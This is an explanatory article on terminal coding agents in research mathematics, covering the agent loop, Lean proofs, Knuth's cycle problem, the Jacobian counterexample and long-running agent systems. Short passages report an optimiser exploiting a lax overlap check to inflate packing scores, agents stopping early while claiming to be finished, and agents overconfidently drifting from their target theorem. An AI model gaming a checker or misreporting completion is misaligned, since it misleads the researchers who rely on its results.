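# Coding agents with shell access in research-level mathematics: capabilities, verification and oversight

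## How terminal agents work, and what counts as research-level mathematics

A large language model is a program that continues a text by repeatedly producing the next piece. A terminal agent is a language model in a loop with a computer's command line, or shell, the text interface programmers use to start programs and manage files. The two best-known are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which the companies built to write software. In 2025 and 2026, mathematicians and the companies' own staff also used them to work on open conjectures and to do the slow work of rewriting proofs in a language that a computer can check.

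### The loop

The model only produces text. Separate software, called the harness, assembles the model's input, runs the commands the model proposes, stores files, starts further agents and enforces limits. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) gives the most popular definition as agent = model + harness.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agent works. A run begins when a person types an instruction. The harness adds it to the end of a prompt that already contains general instructions, a description of the working folder and the restrictions in force, and a list of tools. One of the tools is the shell, which takes a command, a folder and a time limit. The model reads the whole prompt and responds in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The tokens it writes are called output tokens, and they are the usual measure of how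 much work a run took. The response is either a message to the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If it is a request, the harness runs the command, adds whatever the command printed, including errors, to the prompt, and sends the prompt back to the model. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool request.

That stopping rule does not depend on whether the work is correct, or even finished. The user can cap the number of tool-using turns or the money spent, but according to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, neither cap is on by default, and a run on an open-ended request can take a long time.

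Suppose someone asks an agent whether n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n ≥ 0. The question is old, and the answer is no. In the invented session below, the model has written a short program that lists the primes below 20, to test its primality check, and then prints the first n for which n² + n + 41 is not prime. Lines that begin with a dollar sign are the model's commands, and the rest is what the harness sends back.

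```
$ cat check.py
from math import isqrt

def is_prime(m):
    return m > 1 and all(m % d for d in range(2, isqrt(m)))

print([m for m in range(20) if is_prime(m)])
print(next(n for n in range(100) if not is_prime(n*n + n + 41)))

$ python3 check.py
[2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 13, 15, 17, 19]
44

$ sed -i 's/isqrt(m))/isqrt(m) + 1)/' check.py
$ python3 check.py
[2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19]
40
```

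The 44 is a real counterexample, since the formula gives 2021 = 43 × 47 there, but the list of primes printed above it wrongly includes 4, 6, 8, 9 and 15. Python's `range` leaves out its upper end, so the check never tries the last possible divisor. The model changes that line, runs the file again and gets 40, where the formula gives 41 × 41. The faulty script had counted the values at n = 40 and n = 41 as primes. If the search had stopped at n = 43, it would have found no counterexample, and the agent might have gone on to look for a proof of a false statement. The error was caught because the script had an extra line that printed a list of small primes, which is easy to check. The loop does not require a model to write such a line.

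The model retains nothing between passes, so the harness resends the earlier text each time and the prompt keeps growing. A hundred commands that each add 1,000 tokens produce 100,000 tokens of new text, but the harness sends about five million in total. Bolin explains that this is practical because each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the provider can reuse the computation for that part. The context window is a firmer limit. It is the total number of tokens, read and written, that the model can take into account at one time. As a conversation approaches this limit, the harness replaces the history with a shorter summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that this can lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. In mathematics, the summary might omit a hypothesis that the whole argument depends on.

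An agent can save room in its context window by starting a subagent, a separate copy of the model that does part of the work in its own context window. The subagent's commands and their output stay out of the parent's prompt, and the parent receives a summary at the end. Ten subagents can therefore try ten approaches to a lemma while using little of the parent's context window, but the parent then has only the summary of each attempt to work from.

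### What a shell adds to a chat window

Terminal agents now differ from chat assistants in degree. Liu points out that the chat versions of ChatGPT and Claude can also search the web and execute code. A terminal agent, however, works on the user's own machine, where it can use the files and run any program the user could run from the command line. These programs include computer algebra systems such as SageMath, which do exact symbolic calculations that a model easily gets wrong when it works in prose. The agent can also save notes in files, which outlast its context window, and open them again hours later.

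The shell also lets an agent wait for long computations. In *The Agentic Researcher*, Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) show a session more than eight hours old in which six computations are running on graphics processors while the agent is idle, using no tokens, until a timer prompts it to check them. Their longest session without human intervention lasted over 20 hours. They rank AI assistance by how much work the researcher delegates. Chatbots that answer single queries rank lowest, followed by editor plug-ins that write code but do not execute it, and then command-line agents that run their code and revise it based on the results. The highest level is an agent that follows a research plan for hours or days while the researcher occasionally checks its report.

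One unusually well-documented run combined most of these uses. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, had asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture says that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function that govern the distribution of the primes all lie on one vertical line. Claude did not prove it, but it raised the share of zeros that can be proved to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. The work took two sessions in Claude Code and 31 million output tokens. The first 650 ideas failed. When Sumner asked again, the model spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran 2,400 shell commands, wrote hundreds of Python scripts and made thousands of numerical checks against known zeros. Subagents also downloaded 54 papers to check whether the result was already known. Sumner's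 messages were mostly encouragement.

This account comes from Anthropic, which made the model, although two of its mathematicians validated the paper, two outside experts examined it, and the company published transcripts. It is unclear from the account how much the scripts contributed to the central idea, an inequality about the rank of a quadratic form that a mathematician could write on paper. The uses of the shell that Anthropic describes are tests and literature checks.

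The same access lets a mistaken command do damage, and permission settings therefore determine which commands need a person's approval.

### Lean in three lines

Among the programs that an agent can start, the one that matters most for proofs is the proof assistant. Lean is a programming language in which one writes a theorem together with its proof, and the computer checks every step. Here is a small file:

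```
import Mathlib
theorem even_product (n : ℕ) : Even (n * (n + 1)) := by
  sorry
```

The second line names the theorem, declares n to be a natural number and, after the second colon, states that n(n + 1) is even. (This is why n² + n + 41 is always odd.) The proof goes after `by`, where there is currently only `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean accepts in place of any proof. The file therefore compiles with a warning, but the theorem is not yet proved. Replacing `sorry` with `exact Nat.even_mul_succ_self n` completes the proof by citing a lemma from Mathlib, the community library of mathematics written in Lean.

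Longer proofs use tactics, commands that simplify a goal or split it into smaller ones. Lean tracks the proof state, which consists of the remaining goals and the available hypotheses. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, stress that nobody needs to trust the tactics themselves. The tactics generate a complete formal proof, which a small core of Lean, the kernel, then checks. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from the declared axioms and libraries, but it may still not express what the mathematician had in mind.

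Lean's strictness is an advantage for an agent. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a 2025 post from the software-verification company Galois, describes how the agent builds the file, reads the error messages, considers what might be wrong, edits and builds again, and reports that the proof is often correct after several rounds. The author also had the agent first write each theorem with `sorry` as its proof, then return to the proof as a separate step. This lets a large project take shape before any of its parts are proved, but it also means that a file full of impressive theorems may still lack their proofs.

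### Four things that "solved" can mean

Liu contrasts research with competitions, which have a fixed syllabus, a large archive of past problems and a guarantee that every problem has a solution. In research, there is no guarantee that a solution exists or that known methods can reach it, and some statements, like the continuum hypothesis, are undecidable from the standard axioms. A technique that settled one problem often fails on the next, a single wrong lemma can waste all the work built on it, and the published literature mostly omits failed attempts. A report that an AI has "solved" a mathematical problem may refer to any of four different tasks, not all of which have these features.

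Some hard problems already have a solution that somebody knows. These include Olympiad problems and the ten problems of First Proof, which eleven mathematicians released in February 2026 from their own unpublished research. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), at least a couple of the ten had been open for years before their authors solved them. The First Proof problems are research-level, but whoever attempts them knows that a proof exists. By Liu's account, about five of the solutions from OpenAI's internal model held up under expert review. A supposedly open question can also turn out to have been solved already. Erdős problem 397, one of many questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, had appeared in China's selection test for the 2012 Olympiad team.

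In other cases the task is to find a concrete object. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half the places. Nobody knew one with 668 rows until August 2026, when Levent Alpöge and two colleagues announced that, with Claude's help, they had found matrices for all twelve sizes below 2000 that were still missing. Finding such a table is hard, but a few lines of code can check it. An object can settle a question completely, as when a counterexample refutes a claim about all cases, but a Hadamard matrix with 668 rows leaves open the conjecture that one exists for every multiple of four.

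Proving an open statement usually requires an argument that covers infinitely many cases, and no short program can confirm it. The bound on zeta zeros is an example. Some constructions also need such an argument. Erdős conjectured that among n points in the plane, the number of pairs at distance exactly 1 grows barely faster than n. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved this with arrangements that have at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for a fixed δ above zero and infinitely many values of n. Because these arrangements form an infinite family, only a proof can show that they all have that many pairs.

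Formalising a known proof is a different task. The proof already exists on paper, and the work is to write definitions, fill in missing steps and follow the library's conventions. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes two additions to Mathlib. One is a full proof of Dirichlet's theorem, a nineteenth-century result about primes in arithmetic progressions. The other is a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, without a proof because none existed. Both count as formalisation, so a headline may not make clear whether a proof or only a statement has been formalised.

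That statement was later used to check a proof. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. He published about 17 million lines of Lean and a short note instead of a conventional paper. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified the statement and proof the next day, after two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's version. The open problem was thus proved and formalised together, before any human fully understood the argument.

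Jiang and colleagues use slightly different categories, with a separate one for contributions to an existing code library. They insist that such categories describe different achievements rather than successive stages of progress. Formalising a textbook in a week does not by itself bring an agent closer to resolving an open conjecture.

### From chat models to terminal agents

In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving five of the six problems. Scientific American reported that it had worked without tools or internet access. Also in 2025, an author at Galois used Claude Code to formalise a 2009 computer-science paper, got about halfway in 2,535 lines of Lean, and concluded that doing it by hand would probably have been quicker. In January 2026 the work was still divided between systems. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote proofs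 of several Erdős problems, and Harmonic's Aristotle formalised them in Lean. By March Zimmer and colleagues had published standing instructions and an isolated workspace for using Claude Code or Codex as a mathematics research assistant. In August a terminal agent produced the zeta-zero result, and its user left the mathematical choices to the model.

It is unclear where several of the most famous results of 2026 fit in this sequence, because the companies did not disclose the tools. OpenAI described the model behind the unit-distance disproof as a general-purpose reasoning model that nobody had "scaffolded to search through proof strategies", but did not mention its tools. Science News' *AI cracked an Erdős math problem. Now experts want guardrails* adds that the model used no software specific to mathematics, which rules out a proof assistant but not the ability to run Python, for example.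 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, puts the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000 and supplies Lean certificates, which the model wrote afterwards. OpenAI also released the model's narration of its thinking for each solution, but the announcement does not name the tools the model could use. Alpöge's announcement in November did not say which version of Claude he had used, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

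None of these results shows what shell access contributes, even if the mathematics is correct. The omission matters because the harness can change the outcome. Liu reports that GPT-5.5 Pro, used through its web interface, produced a wrong proof for a question about algebraic groups, while GPT-5.5 found a correct one in 44 minutes inside Rethlas, a harness in which one agent writes proofs and another referees them. Liu selected this comparison and is a co-developer of related systems. Rethlas also adds a referee and a literature search as well as a place to run programs, so the comparison doesn't show how much the shell contributed.

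## Finding constructions and counterexamples by running code

A shell is most obviously useful when the answer to a problem is an object that a program can test, such as a Hadamard matrix with 668 rows. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) say such problems have a generator–verifier gap, meaning that a solution is hard to find but easy to check. They point out that most open problems ask for a proof instead and have no such gap.

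Where the gap exists, an agent can afford to be wrong. It proposes a candidate, the checker rejects it, and the loop continues without anyone having to read the attempt. (Code can also weed out bad ideas in problems that lack a gap, which was the purpose of the numerical tests against known zeta zeros.)

The work tends to follow a cycle. The agent restates the problem as a search through a finite set of candidates and solves the smallest cases by computer. It looks for a pattern in the solutions, writes it as a rule that covers every size, and tests the rule on larger cases. If the rule fails, the agent restates the problem another way. Mathematicians worked like this long before language models. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (Snopov and Magai, 2026) says that the same routine of computing examples, guessing a pattern and testing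 it is common in combinatorics, graph theory and finite group theory.

### Claude's Cycles

*Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) records one such search in unusual detail. In February 2026, the computer scientist Donald Knuth was writing a new volume of *The Art of Computer Programming* and had been stuck for several weeks on a problem about graphs. He reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved half of it in about an hour.

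There are m³ points, each labelled by three coordinates i, j and k that run from 0 to m − 1. Three arrows leave each point, and each raises a different coordinate by 1, with m − 1 wrapping round to 0. The problem is to find a general way, for every m > 2, to divide all 3m³ arrows among three Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips that visit every point exactly once.

Knuth had solved m = 3. His friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by computer for every m from 4 to 16, which suggested that solutions always exist but gave no general rule. Stappers then gave Claude the problem in Knuth's wording and told it to update a notes file after every program it ran. Knuth does not name the harness, but Claude wrote and ran Python files and kept its notes on disk, as a terminal agent does.

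The notes list 31 explorations. Claude first restated the problem. The three trips must leave each point by different arrows, so a solution assigns the arrows to the trips in one of six ways at every point. For m = 3 that gives 6²⁷ combinations, about 10²¹, and a brute-force search was too slow. Simple formulas for choosing the assignments also failed. Claude then tried a zigzag route that visited every point, but could not divide the leftover arrows into two more trips.

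At exploration 15, Claude found a better restatement. Every arrow raises i + j + k by 1, so the points fall into m layers according to s, the remainder when i + j + k is divided by m, and every trip passes through the layers in order. An exhaustive search with the choices organised by layer found a solution for m = 3 in a tenth of a second. Simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a change for the worse, found one for m = 4. No general pattern emerged from these solutions, and after exploration 25 Claude wrote: "SA can find solutions but cannot give a general construction. Need pure math."

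In exploration 27, Claude came close by rotating the coordinates of one trip to produce the other two. Each of the three was a valid round trip for every m from 3 to 9, but they used the same arrows at 3(m − 1) points, and in exploration 29 Claude showed that no repair of that kind could work. It then returned to a solution that simulated annealing had found in exploration 20 and noticed that, within each layer, the choice depended on a single coordinate. In exploration 31, it turned this pattern into a program that worked for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11.

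Claude sometimes stopped on random errors during the session, and Stappers had to restart it, losing some of the earlier results. He also had to remind it repeatedly to keep its notes up to date.

Knuth simplified the program and printed it in C. The Python version below uses the same rule and checks it for three values of m.

```
$ cat cycles.py
def choice(i, j, k, m):
    s = (i + j + k) % m
    if s == 0:
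        return "012" if j == m - 1 else "210"
    if s == m - 1:
        return "210" if i == 0 else "120"
    return "201" if i == m - 1 else "102"

def trip_length(c, m):
    v, steps = [0, 0, 0], 0
    while True:
        a = int(choice(*v, m)[c])
        v[a] = (v[a] + 1) % m
        steps += 1
        if v == [0, 0, 0]:
            return steps

for m in (3, 4, 5):
    print(m, [trip_length(c, m) for c in range(3)])

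$ python3 cycles.py
3 [27, 27, 27]
4 [8, 32, 16]
5 [125, 125, 125]
```

The function `choice` returns three digits, one for each trip, where 0 means "raise i", 1 means "raise j" and 2 means "raise k". The digits are always different, so no two trips use the same arrow. The program follows each trip from the point 000 and counts the steps until it returns. A trip that first returns after 27 steps has visited 27 different points, because repeating a point before then would have put it in a loop that never reached 000. For m = 3 there are only 27 points, so the first line of output proves that the rule works in that case. The last line does the same for m = 5. The rule fails for m = 4, where the trips return after 8, 32 and 16 steps instead of 64.

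### Why a run of successes is not a proof

Stappers ran Claude's program for every odd m from 3 to 101, and it worked each time. These tests didn't prove that it works for every odd m, since a pattern can hold in many cases before failing. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every integer n from 0 to 39 but not for n = 40.

Knuth wrote the proof himself. In the first trip, i changes only when s = 0 and j = m − 1, so all m² points with the same i come one after another. While i = 0, k increases by two (modulo m) each time the trip returns to layer s = 0. If m is odd, these steps eventually reach every value of k, and the trip covers all m² points with i = 0 before i changes. If m is even, they reach only half the values, which is why the first trip at m = 4 closed after 8 steps. Similar arguments cover the other values of i and the other two trips. Kim Morrison, from the Lean community,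 formalised Knuth's proof within days.

Knuth also measured how misleading a small case can be. He stretched single round trips for m = 3 to larger odd m by treating every coordinate strictly between 0 and m − 1 as if it were 1. The alphabetically first trip for m = 3, stretched to m = 5, closes after 75 steps instead of 125. Of the 11,502 round trips for m = 3, only 1,012 still work at m = 5, and 16 of those fail at m = 7. The remaining 996 work for every odd m, although the computations at 5 and 7 alone do not prove this. From these 996, Knuth worked out that exactly 760 rules of the same type as Claude's, including Claude's own, solve the problem for all odd m.

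The even values of m took longer. The case m = 2 was already known to be impossible, and Claude found solutions for m = 4, 6 and 8 but no general rule. When Stappers asked it to continue, it got stuck and eventually could no longer write and run its own programs correctly. Another four-hour session produced a program that built part of a solution and searched for the rest. Then Ho Boon Suan, a friend of Knuth's in Singapore, used GPT-5.3-Codex to generate a rule for even m ≥ 8. He tested it on every even m up to 200 and on random values up to 2000, where the graph has 8 billion points. Knuth declared the even case settled only after GPT-5.4 Pro had written a 14-page proof, which he called "apparently flawless", and Keston Aquino-Michaels had found a simpler construction with the help of GPT and Claude. Knuth reports a Lean check only for the odd case.

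*An Alternative Hamiltonian Decomposition of the Three-Dimensional Torus Digraph* gives a simpler rule for odd m, in which the direction depends only on s and on whether j is 0 or m − 1. Knuth credits the rule to Maximilian Reitbauer. Reitbauer told him that he had found the proof by pasting text back and forth between GPT 5.4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, so this step did not need an agent with shell access.

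### The Jacobian counterexample

A construction that has to work for every m needs a proof, but a single counterexample is enough to disprove a conjecture, as happened to a famous one in July 2026.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which use n polynomials to send each point with n complex coordinates to another such point. The partial derivatives of these polynomials form an n × n table, and its determinant, the Jacobian determinant, is itself a polynomial. If the determinant is nonzero at a point, the map has an inverse near that point. Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured in 1939 that if the determinant is a nonzero constant, the whole map has an inverse, also made of polynomials. Two points with the same image under such a map would disprove the conjecture, since no inverse could send that image back to both.

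On 19 July, during the World Cup final, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Harvard posted a map in three dimensions that does this. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) reports that he found it with Claude Fable 5, and that he thanked the model along with Akhil Mathew, the mathematician who had suggested the problem. The map is:

```
F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),
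               y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),
               2x − 3x²y − x³z )
```

Two checks are enough, starting with the determinant. Near the origin the map is approximately (z, y, 2x), whose determinant is −2. When a computer algebra system expands the full determinant, every term containing x, y or z cancels, so it is −2 everywhere.

The other check is to find points with the same image. The map sends (0, 0, −1/4) to (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. The first component is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, so the image is the same. The map also sends a third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to this image. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz soon checked the counterexample independently in Isabelle, another proof assistant (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian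 Conjecture*, 2026).

It is not public whether Fable 5 ran any code to find the map. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) names Claude Code as the tool for the zeta-zero result but mentions the Jacobian conjecture only in a footnote, which says that a prompt with similar encouragement had helped. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* (2026) relays a claim by the OpenAI researcher Aaron Lou that an internal version of Codex had found essentially the same counterexample on its own, but the article gives no details of that run. The result shows how useful a generator–verifier gap is, but without these details it is not evidence about terminal agents.

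Mathematicians also disagree about what kind of search could have found it. Andrew Blumberg of Columbia told Mashable that there are many polynomials and that machines can check them more easily than people can, which makes the discovery sound like brute force. Terence Tao concludes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026) that a blind search would be very unlikely to succeed. The determinant of a degree-seven map in three variables could have degree 18, and all of its coefficients except the constant one have to vanish. That makes 1,329 conditions (the post gives 1,299, an arithmetical slip), but the map's three polynomials have only 120 coefficients each, or 360 in total, to adjust. The Next Web quotes the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, who cautioned that it had not been a one-line prompt.

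The explanation came afterwards. Tao's version starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the linear polynomial, so three pairs give the same product. However, if the linear and quadratic polynomials have no root in common, a small change to the cubic cannot swap their roots, and the pair can be recovered from any nearby cubic. The multiplication is therefore locally invertible but three-to-one overall. The remaining step is to restrict the pairs to a subset that polynomial changes of coordinates turn into ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao shows by calculation that this is possible, but admits he has no fully satisfactory geometric reason for it.

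In hindsight, a person could have found the map by hand. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) starts from a simple guess, made after the counterexample was known, that the third component should be x + x²y + x³z, and arrives at essentially the same map. (Replacing x by x/2, y by −4y/3 and z by −8z in the last line of F gives exactly the guessed polynomial.)

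The conjecture is now known to be false in every dimension from three upwards, because the three-dimensional counterexample can be extended by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. In *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Gao (2026) constructs higher-dimensional examples that do not arise in this way, with Claude Fable 5 and Codex assisting in the proofs and checks. The two-dimensional case is still open, although mathematicians have confirmed it for maps of degree up to 100.

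### A plain agent against evolutionary search

Before terminal agents became common, researchers built dedicated systems for problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The best-known is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) describes the general method. The system starts with a program that produces a candidate object, and a language model writes variations of the program. A checker scores each variation, and the system puts a selection of good and varied programs into the next prompt. Some of these systems need thousands of lines of code to manage this process.

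Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Optimize Algorithms Autonomously?*, left all of that out. They gave Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, a description of the problem, a naive starting solution and a scoring script, and let it run without asking permission for its commands. They chose three problems on which the dedicated systems had published scores:

- Circle packing: place 26 circles in a unit square without overlap so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible.
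- Erdős minimum overlap: split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal halves so that no single difference between a number in one half and a number in the other occurs too often. The agent searches for a step function, which describes how densely one half is spread and gives an upper bound on a constant in the problem.
- The first autocorrelation inequality: find a nonnegative function on a short interval such that the peak of its convolution with itself is as low as possible relative to the square of its integral. Any such function also gives an upper bound on a constant.

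| Problem | Claude Code | Best published score | Agent's running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63598844 | 2.63598308 (ThetaEvolve) | 16.6 hours |
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.38086945 | 0.38087532 (TTT-Discover) | 30.8 hours |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.5028628969 | 1.5028628983 (TTT-Discover) | 40.4 hours |

The agent beat the published score on all three with some help from the researchers, though by margins of only about five millionths, six millionths and one billionth. On circle packing, it reached 2.50 and was ready to stop, unaware that much higher scores were possible. It switched to different methods after the researchers told it the record and said they believed it could do better. On the overlap problem, it announced a final result after several tests produced no further improvement. Within minutes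 of receiving a short message requesting larger gains, it found that dividing the function into more steps lowered the score. Its earlier tests had shown only that the solution was hard to improve with the number of steps it was using.

The agent could also search the web, where it found its best reformulation of the packing problem. While stuck at 2.57, it found a GitHub discussion of a packing that scored 2.635977. It copied the method, which adjusts the centres and radii together instead of one after the other, and its score rose to 2.619. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* cites a large AlphaEvolve study in which the formulation of a problem could decide whether the system improved on a known bound or got stuck.

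Liu and colleagues therefore do not present the comparison as fair. The dedicated systems may not have had access to the same information, the table compares the agent's results with their published scores, and the agent's runs may not be repeatable. The agent also lacked the orderly record of past attempts that an evolutionary system keeps. On the autocorrelation problem, it ran the same optimisation routine more than 15 times, concluding each time that the routine was too slow or barely helped. The experiment does show that an agent with a scoring script, long running times and a little encouragement can match specialised software on problems of this kind.

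### When the checker is wrong

During the packing run, one method produced scores that looked better but came from circles that overlapped very slightly. The check allowed a small numerical error, and the optimiser exploited it. The agent noticed and corrected this. When a packing beats the previous record only in the sixth decimal place, the amount of overlap the check allows can determine whether the packing counts as a record.

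Benchmarks built from open problems face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Adamczewski and Bloom review two. HorizonMath has 101 problems, some of which ask for an exact formula for a number that is known only numerically. It accepts a formula that agrees with the known value to high precision. But a program could pass by storing the digits or computing the number numerically, so HorizonMath uses a language model to reject such answers. Numerical agreement is still only strong evidence that a formula is correct, and HorizonMath recommends treating accepted formulas as conjectures until someone proves them.

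FrontierMath Open Problems has 50 problems, each with a custom checking program. In July 2026 its maintainers removed two problems because their checkers "would not detect correct solutions with high enough fidelity", meaning they might reject correct answers. Even a well-written checker can only confirm that an object works and cannot show that no such object exists. By the benchmark's own estimate, between 10% and 40% of its problems have no solution of the required kind, so an agent that fails on one may have had nothing to find. Adamczewski and Bloom offer their own benchmark, which requires Lean proofs, as an alternative.

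### Adding a computer algebra system

The experiments so far do not isolate what the model gained from running code. Snopov and Magai come closer to doing so by giving 15 systems the same 133 problems, drawn from recent research papers, with and without access to SageMath. The answers were numbers or formulas that could be compared with the published ones. Models with SageMath could also look up documentation, and they had at most 15 tool calls per problem.

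Every system improved with tools, by 9.7 percentage points on average. Qwen 3.7-Max gained the most, rising from 42.1% to 69.9%, and Kimi gained the least, at 1.5 points. GPT-5.5 had the highest score both without tools (67.7%) and with them (75.2%), a gain of ten problems out of 133. The gains were largest in combinatorics, where the average score rose from 41% to 60%, and small in number theory and partial differential equations. Tools sometimes hindered the models, as four problems were solved only by models without them.

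The strongest models used SageMath sparingly. GPT-5.5 and the Claude Opus models typically finished after three or four rounds, which Snopov and Magai interpret as checking an answer the model had already reached by reasoning. Longer computation was mostly a sign that a model was stuck. DeepSeek 3.2 used its full allowance on 90 of the 133 problems and got fewer than half of them right.

These figures do not carry over directly to terminal agents. The models had no shell, and each SageMath call started afresh and stopped after 45 seconds, so a model could not reuse variables from an earlier call or leave a long search running, as a terminal agent can. The version with tools also had a different prompt and access to documentation, so the 9.7 points do not measure the effect of SageMath alone. The scoring was imperfect too, because a panel of language models overruled the automatic check to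 accept between 23% and 44% of the answers counted as correct.

The scores don't show how much evidence an agent had for its answer. One problem asked for formulas for two quantities attached to a family of knots, indexed by two whole numbers p and k. SageMath has no command for either quantity. With k = 1, GPT-5.5 computed a related polynomial for p = 2 to 6 and found that the largest gap between successive exponents was always p − 1. It proposed p − 1 as the first formula, relying on a known theory that links the gaps to the quantity. It found the second formula, (p − 2)/2 rounded down, from a similar table for p up to 8, then repeated the calculations for other values of k. The benchmark could mark the answer against formulas from a 2024 paper by Himeno and Teragaito. Without that paper, the agent would have had two conjectures, each supported by a handful of small cases.

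## Working for days: notes, subagents and internal review

Agents are more likely to repeat earlier work on long runs. On the autocorrelation problem, Claude Code kept returning to a routine it had already rejected. After the harness summarises the early hours of a run, or a new session begins, the agent's context may no longer show what it has already tried.

Agents can appear to be making progress while they are failing. In *LeanMarathon*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) assigned a team of agents to formalize a research paper about irrational sums in Lean. After about twelve days, the agents had filed 137 problem reports, restarted their plan about eight times and written 12,910 lines of Lean that still contained 26 `sorry` placeholders, but they had proved none of the four target theorems. The agent in charge of repairs had never seen the paper's proof, so when a lemma got stuck it invented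 new machinery to support it, and each repair moved the plan further from the paper. The researchers then ran two repair passes with access to the original proof. These passes correctly identified the problem, but the plan had drifted too far to be saved.

Zhang and colleagues call the missing quality "agent durability". A durable system stays coherent for hours, keeps to the intended theorem, judges its failures accurately and does not let one wrong decision ruin the rest of the work. In their experience, an agent working alone repairs one part of a proof by breaking another, is overconfident about its output, and cannot return to the intended theorem once it has drifted from it. It may go on proving correct lemmas that no longer lead to the theorem.

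### Notes, tests and version control

The simplest remedies are ordinary files. Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026) is a tutorial for scientists who leave Claude Code running on a computing cluster. It recommends an instructions file that states what the project must deliver and what the agent should do first in every new session. The harness keeps this file in the context window automatically. Zimmer and colleagues use a similar file for rules such as changing only one variable per experiment and doing a quick sanity check before a full evaluation. An agent can still fail to follow a rule in its prompt. Stappers had to keep reminding Claude to update its notes on Knuth's problem.

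A progress file carries the agent's memory from one session to the next. Anthropic's tutorial suggests that it list the current status, finished tasks, known limitations, measured accuracy and failed approaches, with the reason each one failed. It ranks the failed approaches as the most important part, because later sessions will otherwise repeat them. Without a reason, a note such as "simulated annealing did not work" might put an agent off a good method, whereas "simulated annealing finds solutions for m = 3 and 4 but no general rule" leaves it free to study those solutions, which is how Claude eventually solved the odd case of Knuth's problem.

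An agent's notes can repeat its mistakes, so its work also needs an independent test. The tutorial's example is a program that predicts the pattern of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the Big Bang. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the program over a few days, with several restarts, and compared its output throughout with that of CLASS, an established program for the same calculation. The model made mistakes that a cosmologist would have spotted at once, but the comparison kept exposing them, and the two programs' results ended up less than one per cent apart. The agent should run such tests before saving each piece of work with Git, which stores successive versions of a project. If a later change breaks something, the agent can then return to a version that passed.

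Agents also stop too early. The tutorial calls this agentic laziness and gives the example of a model that finishes part of a task and then says it is getting late. The usual fix is a loop that restarts the agent whenever it stops and prompts it to check whether it has finished, up to a fixed number of times. This works well if "finished" means matching a reference program to within 0.1%. In mathematics there may be no reference program, and then the loop ends when the model reports that it has finished.

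None of this helps an agent recognise that its whole approach is hopeless. Zimmer and colleagues report that their agents can pursue an unproductive direction for too long, especially when the research plan lacks detail. A detailed record of a bad approach may even make that approach easier to continue. Fresh subagents partly address this problem because they start with only their instructions, not the history.

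### Keeping one mistake from spreading

After the twelve-day failure, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt their system and started again on the same paper. All of its agents run on Codex with GPT-5.5 and share one Lean file, called the blueprint. It contains every definition and lemma in both Lean and ordinary prose, and records which results depend on which. Every proof starts as a `sorry`.

Four kinds of agent work on the blueprint. The Blueprinter writes the first version. The Target-Reviewer compares the main theorems with the statements that the researchers supplied, and cannot edit anything. Each Worker receives one lemma whose prerequisites already have proofs. It checks whether the statement makes sense, looks for an easy counterexample, and only then tries to prove the lemma. The harness rejects any edit the Worker makes outside a small region around that lemma. The Refiner handles problems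 that affect several lemmas, and it must now consult the original paper.

A change enters the shared file only after passing seven automatic checks. One is that Lean accepts the file. Another is that each lemma is used in a later result, since an unused lemma is a sign of drift. When a Worker goes wrong, the result is therefore usually one rejected change.

| Target | Main theorems | Lemmas and theorems proved | Agent working time | Cost at API prices |
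|---|---|---|---|---|
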